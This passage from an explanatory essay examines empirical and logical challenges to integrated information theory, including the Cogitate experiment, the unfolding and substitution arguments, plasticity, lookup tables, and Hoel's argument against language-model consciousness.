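- Areas that respond to faces or objects should stay synchronised with early visual areas throughout.

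The results supported the first prediction. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using data from electrodes at the back of the brain, compared with about 70 per cent using data from the prefrontal electrodes. Combining the two did not improve accuracy. But the consortium had agreed beforehand that this prediction was not critical for IIT.

The results for the second prediction were mixed. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 showed activity that tracked how long the picture lasted. Information about whether the picture was a face or an object also persisted, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The magnetic recordings did not support the prediction.

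The third prediction failed on the measure chosen in advance. Synchrony with early visual areas was brief, occurred at lower frequencies than predicted, and mostly reflected the brain's immediate response to the picture appearing. IIT's supporters objected that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and that the analysis included electrodes without the sustained activity the original plan required. Ferrante and colleagues say the results were similar with only electrodes that responded to the pictures, but that is a looser condition than sustained activity. The failure is a real problem for IIT but not a decisive one, because so few electrodes lay in the early visual areas.

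A prediction of global workspace theory also failed. The theory's supporters had expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern at the predicted times. According to the 2026 article *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict on either theory, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory at once because supporters can revise secondary assumptions and keep the core. Lakatos judged such revisions by whether they lead to new discoveries or only protect the theory.

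The unfolding argument's authors could accept all these findings and still deny that the study tested IIT's central claim. The predictions also depended on further assumptions, such as where in the brain Φ is highest and what kind of synchrony indicates integration. When a prediction fails, supporters can give up one of those assumptions instead of the claim. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could change the proposed biology while keeping the core. Lasting synchrony would have been just as ambiguous, because a functionalist could have said that visual areas keep exchanging information for as long as there is something to see.

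In their abstract, however, they conclude that the missing synchrony contradicts the claim that network connectivity specifies consciousness. This conclusion is stronger than their own caveats allow, because the result contradicts only a prediction about one kind of connectivity in one part of the brain.

### A quantity nobody has computed

The most direct test of strong IIT would be to compute Φ for a person's brain and compare it with what the person reports. Nobody can do this, and the brain's size is only one reason. Barrett and colleagues explain that the calculation requires the probability of each possible next state, given only the present state. It must also be repeated for every way of dividing the system into units and time steps, to find the division that gives the largest result. Under the divisions that researchers normally use for the brain, the next state depends on earlier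 states as well as the present one, so the formula gives no definite answer.

Barrett and colleagues object when researchers call measures such as PCI "approximations" of Φ, because Φ has no defined value for the brain and so nobody can calculate how far PCI is from it. Newton's theory, by contrast, approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how far apart the two answers may be. Using PCI in place of Φ is more like using a country's economic output as a rough guide to its standard of living. When researchers compared several stand-ins for Φ on simple simulated systems, the same adjustment often raised some and lowered others.

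This problem is separate from the unfolding argument, and IIT's developers might be able to solve it. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether revising the mathematics can succeed. If it did, and Φ matched people's reports perfectly, the match would be impressive evidence for a link between Φ and consciousness in humans, but it wouldn't show whether a feedforward replacement would leave the experience intact.

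### Is IIT scientific?

In September 2023, more than 100 academics signed an online letter that called IIT pseudoscience. As The New York Times (2025) reported, they argued that the Cogitate experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. They made their case at more length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Their paper, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), whose many authors include Herzog, argues that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle.

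In a reply in the same journal, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues maintained that IIT starts from experience and accounts for it in "objective, testable terms". They pointed to decades of conceptual, mathematical and experimental work, and took the accusation as a sign of crisis among those who explain consciousness as a kind of computation. They also dismissed the 2023 letter as having "much fervor and little fact". In a third contribution, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and looked for lessons the field could draw from the clash.

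The two sides are largely talking about different claims. Tononi and colleagues can cite predictions about human brains that researchers have tested, including one that failed on its agreed measure, and pseudoscientists seldom agree in advance on what would count against them. Their critics are right that none of those tests examined the claim that experience is identical to a cause–effect structure. But Ferrante and colleagues also found the core of global workspace theory hard to test directly. Having an untestable core is a reason to call IIT in particular unscientific only if its rivals' cores are easier to test.

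## Does unfolding always work, and does the argument rule out functionalist theories too?

The unfolding argument counts against IIT in particular only if recurrent systems have feedforward equivalents, as P2 states, and functionalist theories pass the test that IIT fails. Critics dispute both points.

### Timing, damage and continuous experience

In a 2021 seminar talk, *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, Marius Usher of Tel Aviv University argued that the universal approximation theorem doesn't establish a robust equivalence between the two kinds of network. Usher thinks the equivalence may hold only for static functions, which turn one input pattern into one output pattern, and not for patterns over time. This is a fair objection to relying on the theorem alone, but copying a network once per time step doesn't require the theorem,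 and it reproduces the intermediate steps as well as the final output. In the toy network, A1, A2 and A3 take the same values as A at the first, second and third steps.

Damage is a harder case. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolded networks tend to behave differently from the originals once someone intervenes on them, and they can't repair themselves. Cutting the connection from B to A in the toy network affects every later step, but cutting the connection from B1 to A2 in the copy leaves the one from B2 to A3 intact. A builder could add an extra input that switches off all the matching connections, but only for kinds of damage the builder foresaw. The same article estimates that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. Nobody is going to build such a copy, but the argument requires only that one be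 possible.

Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, object that most theories of consciousness deal with brief, separate moments, typically of 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas experience flows and can span a few seconds. For example, a listener hears the sung words "Hey Jude" as one phrase, although they come one after the other. They cite the dispute over the unfolding argument as a prime example of the problems this mismatch causes.

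An unfolded network runs in separate steps, and Albantakis and colleagues accept the equivalence only for "discrete" recurrent systems. However, the steps can be as short as the builder likes. If no measurement could distinguish a copy's reports from the original's, that would be enough for P2. We couldn't tell from those reports whether experience could flow in the copy, but that is a separate question.

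### Networks that rewire themselves

Brains also change their own connections as they work, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in June 2026, Vikas O'Reilly-Shah, A. M. Selvitella and Aaron Schurger prove that rapid plasticity breaks the equivalence. Schurger also co-wrote the 2019 argument. The proof compares a recurrent network whose connection strengths change quickly with a feedforward network whose connection strengths never change. Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism* (2026) adds the qualification that the feedforward network can't keep up "over unbounded time".

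Over a fixed run, a builder can restore the equivalence by treating the connection strengths as part of the network's state. Suppose the toy network's connection from B to A has strength 1 but drops to 0 permanently once A and B are both 1. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, this happens after the second step, so the output is 0 instead of 1. The unfolded version of this network has an extra unit, W, at each step to hold the current strength. W2 takes its value from W1, A2 and B2. A3 combines B2 with the third input if W2 is 1, and otherwise copies the third input.

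All the connections in this copy are fixed and run forward, yet it gives the same output as the self-changing original for all eight possible inputs. The method can copy any network that changes its connections by a definite rule, at least to any desired precision, because the network's activity and connection strengths at one step determine both at the next.

Every experiment ends, so P2 needs a copy to work only for a run of fixed length. No copy of fixed size would work forever, but this was already true without plasticity, since even the original toy network needed new units for a fourth input. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, similarly notes that the proofs don't fully distinguish the contribution of plasticity from that of recurrence.

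O'Reilly-Shah also argues that nobody can specify a brain's inputs in advance, because they depend on its continuing exchange with its surroundings. But an unfolded network doesn't need its inputs specified in advance, because each layer can take its input when it arrives and the network already covers every possible sequence. Plasticity makes the unfolded network larger, but still possible.

The 2026 version concludes only that the unfolding argument doesn't prevent researchers from investigating whether plasticity or recurrence matters for consciousness. Even this offers little help to IIT. In the blog post *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be*, O'Reilly-Shah writes that the unfolding argument is strongest against IIT, which computes Φ from a snapshot of the system. In a brain that keeps changing, one would have to take that snapshot repeatedly.

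### A robot with a simulated brain

In their 2022 rejoinder, Herzog and colleagues offered a version of the argument that doesn't need P2. They imagine a robot controlled by a computer that simulates a human brain, so the robot talks and acts as a person would. The computer can update the simulated connections for as long as it runs, so plasticity and unlimited time are no longer obstacles. This version assumes instead that a computer can simulate whatever in the brain produces behaviour.

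IIT's proponents accept that such a machine is possible in principle. Albantakis and colleagues write that a digital computer might emulate any function that conscious humans perform, yet experience nothing, or at least nothing like what we experience. The dilemma about the feedforward twin therefore also applies to the robot.

Critics compare the robot with the philosopher Ned Block's China-brain thought experiment. Block imagined each person in China doing the job of one neuron and passing signals by radio to control an artificial body. Together they would have the functional organisation of a brain, but Block doubted that the system would feel anything, and took this as an objection to functionalism. Someone who shares his doubt can also deny that the robot is conscious, so the robot doesn't refute IIT. But the comparison doesn't answer the charge that IIT is untestable, because doubting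 that an imagined system is conscious doesn't test the theory experimentally.

### The substitution argument

Kleiner (2020) rejected P4 and used the unfolding argument's premises against almost every theory. Kleiner and Hoel built on this analysis in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021), where they developed a general "substitution argument" that includes unfolding as one example.

They describe an experiment as producing a set of data, o. One part of it, such as a button press, is evidence of what the subject experiences. Another part, such as a brain scan, is what the theory uses to make its prediction. Let inf(o) be the experience that researchers infer from the report, and pred(o) the set of experiences that the theory allows. The theory fails the test if inf(o) is not in pred(o). The argument then runs as follows:

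1. Take a system for which the inference and the prediction agree.
2. Replace it with a system that gives the same report but differs so much inside that the theory's new prediction has nothing in common with the old one.
3. Because the report is the same, infer the same experience.
4. That experience can't fit both predictions, so either the theory is wrong about one of the systems or the inference is wrong.

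Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a replacement exists for every possible report if the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions. It follows that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

A lookup table shows how this affects functionalist theories because it removes nearly all the processing. It is a stored list that pairs every possible sequence of inputs with an output. The toy network's table would have eight rows, but a system that received one of ten inputs at each of 100 steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kleiner and Hoel mention such tables only as a less reasonable example and rely mainly on neural networks and general-purpose computers.

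Suppose that a network with a global workspace receives a picture of a cat, broadcasts this information internally, and reports "cat". Engineers then replace it with a feedforward copy, and later with a lookup table:

| System | Report | Experience inferred from the report | Prediction if consciousness requires broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a workspace | "Cat" | Seeing a cat | Seeing a cat |
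| Feedforward copy of the workspace | "Cat" | Seeing a cat | Seeing a cat |
| Lookup table | "Cat" | Seeing a cat | No experience |

The feedforward copy causes no conflict, as the 2019 paper claimed. The lookup table does, because it gives the right answer without broadcasting anything.

A workspace theorist could avoid the conflict by defining consciousness as whatever information is available for report. But then the predicted experience would always be part of what the system can report, so no experiment could reveal a mismatch. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory whose predictions depend strictly on the report data is either already false or impossible to falsify. They say this arguably applies to some versions of global workspace theory.

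Kleiner and Hoel blame the usual way of testing theories rather than any one theory. A physicist can measure the motion of a gas's molecules and check the temperature separately with a thermometer, but consciousness researchers have no instrument that responds to experience itself. They suggest looking for "lenient dependency", in which reports and internal data constrain each other without either determining the other. In 2021 Kleiner and Hoel knew of no theory that achieved this. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues now propose plasticity as an example.

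### Does a lookup table have a workspace?

The 2022 rejoinder answers that if we define a workspace by its function, the lookup table has one too. The theory would then make the same prediction for the table as for the network, and step 2 would fail.

In 2023, Usher, Negro, Hilla Jacobson and Tsuchiya replied that this treats two different algorithms as one. One program may sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, while another gets the same result by sorting each half and then merging them. If a workspace and a table count as the same merely because their outputs match, functionalism becomes behaviourism. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, they say that the unfolding argument's supporters describe functions at too low a resolution. They add that IIT and recurrent processing theory also allow consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract network structure,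 so at a finer resolution both might count as functionalist.

Ganesh (2020) had defended functionalism differently in *C-Wars*, a reply to a draft of Kleiner and Hoel's paper. Ganesh considers a machine with four internal states, which a theory links to experiences. For example, the theory might predict that the machine is happy when it gets the input 1 and moves from state 00 to state 10. An engineer then builds a machine with eight states and the same outputs, in which the corresponding move is from 000 to 001. Applying the old rule to the new labels might give the prediction "sad", which looks like a substitution.

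Ganesh objects that the rule was never defined for the new labels. Researchers must first work out which new state plays the same role as each old one, and once they do, the prediction will still be "happy". Skipping this step is like putting polar coordinates into a formula written for Cartesian ones.

This is a good defence for unfolded networks, where A1, A2 and A3 clearly play the part of A. But such a translation can cover too many systems. In the original toy network, the inputs 1,1 always lead to the state in which A and B are both 1, so one could pair the table's entry for 1,1 with that state, and do the same for every other input sequence. The table would then count as having all the network's states, although it only retrieves answers that someone worked out beforehand. To exclude the table, a functionalist has to require that the states cause one another in the right way, which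 is a requirement about causes inside the system, though a more abstract one than IIT's.

The crucial step is therefore step 3, which treats the table's report as equally good evidence of experience. In his talk, Usher gave a sensible reason to reject this step. He appealed to Block's Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a store of all sensible conversations. Once we know how Blockhead works, its replies no longer seem to show that it understands anything. But this reason depends on Blockhead's internal workings, and P4 rules out treating those as evidence about consciousness.

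If functionalists may dismiss the table because of how it works inside, IIT's defenders may dismiss the feedforward twin because of its wiring. If neither side may appeal to internal workings, a theory that requires real broadcasting fails along with IIT. A functionalist can point out that the twin still carries out the original's computations, whereas the table carries out almost none. This difference is real, but it justifies treating the twin and the table differently only if computation matters for consciousness and wiring doesn't, which is the point in dispute. So the unfolding argument by itself gives no reason to prefer functionalism to IIT.

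Kleiner and Hoel resist limiting the inference to humans because, they argue, the behaviour of other species would then provide no evidence about consciousness. This would be a serious problem when, for example, an octopus seems to be in pain. But researchers can consider non-human behaviour without trusting all reports equally. They can give behaviour more weight when they have no simpler explanation for it, and they do have one for the behaviour of a lookup table.

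### Hard criteria for every theory

The argument's authors had meanwhile made it one of four proposed criteria for theories of consciousness. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applies these criteria to 13 influential theories.

Another requires a theory to explain cases where the brain processes the same thing sometimes consciously and sometimes not. In one masking experiment, people don't see a briefly shown arrow, yet they respond faster to a second arrow if it points the same way. A theory must explain what changes when the first arrow becomes visible. It must also explain more than one such effect, since a model with six neurons can explain binocular rivalry without being a theory of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues add that introspection alone isn't enough, because people can't introspect on an arrow they didn't see.

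They call the criteria neutral about metaphysics but acknowledge a strong link to behaviour. Johannes Fahrenfort and Simon van Gaal objected that most of the criteria aren't neutral, because they concern whether systems are functionally equivalent. They argued that researchers should judge empirical theories by how well their proposed mechanisms explain the data. Haun and Tsuchiya thought the criteria reasonable for functionalists but of little use to someone who starts from experience.

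Both objections are stronger against the unfolding criterion than against the masking criterion. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, offers a mechanism for masking that researchers can test without deciding whether wiring or function ultimately matters. The unfolding criterion assumes P3 and P4, so a theorist who rejects those premises has no reason to accept it as a neutral test.

### Programs and language models

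In December 2025 Hoel extended the substitution argument from physical systems to programs. Every computable function f has a shortest program that computes it, which Hoel calls K(f). A theory might attribute consciousness to a system because the system runs another program, N, that computes f. If the theory makes different predictions for N and K(f), it is falsified under the substitution argument, because the two programs produce identical outputs. If it makes the same prediction for every program that computes f, the prediction depends only on input and output, and Hoel calls the theory trivial.

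Hoel applies this dilemma to large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose connection strengths stay fixed once companies deploy them. He argues that these models are much closer than brains are to substitutes such as lookup tables, which no non-trivial theory could count as conscious. He concludes that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count today's language models as conscious, and therefore that they are not conscious. He thinks humans differ because they learn continually, so a theory that ties consciousness to continual learning can avoid both halves of the dilemma.

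The theorem relies on step 3, as the earlier argument did. A mismatch falsifies a theory only if the shortest program's outputs are good evidence of experience. If they are, a language model's identical outputs should be equally good evidence that it is conscious. Otherwise, a theory can treat N and K(f) differently without being falsified.

The charge of triviality is also hasty, because a theory that concerns only inputs and outputs can still conflict with what people report. Suppose a theory holds that people consciously see a picture only if they could describe it a minute later. If someone says "I see it" but can describe nothing a minute later, the theory conflicts with that report, and researchers would have to decide which behaviour to trust.

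Hoel also assumes that a falsifiable, non-trivial theory of consciousness exists and covers every conscious system. Without that assumption, the argument would show at most that science can't establish whether language models are conscious, not that they lack consciousness.

The exemption for learning systems has the same weakness as the plasticity proof. Over a fixed run, a feedforward network can carry the changing connection strengths forward as part of its state, and a lookup table can list the response to every possible history of learning. The contrast with language models isn't sharp either, because Schlag and colleagues showed that a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind these models, is equivalent to a recurrent network whose connection strengths change with its activity. If the existence of such substitutes over a fixed run is enough to rule out consciousness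 in a language model, it threatens theories of human consciousness in the same way.
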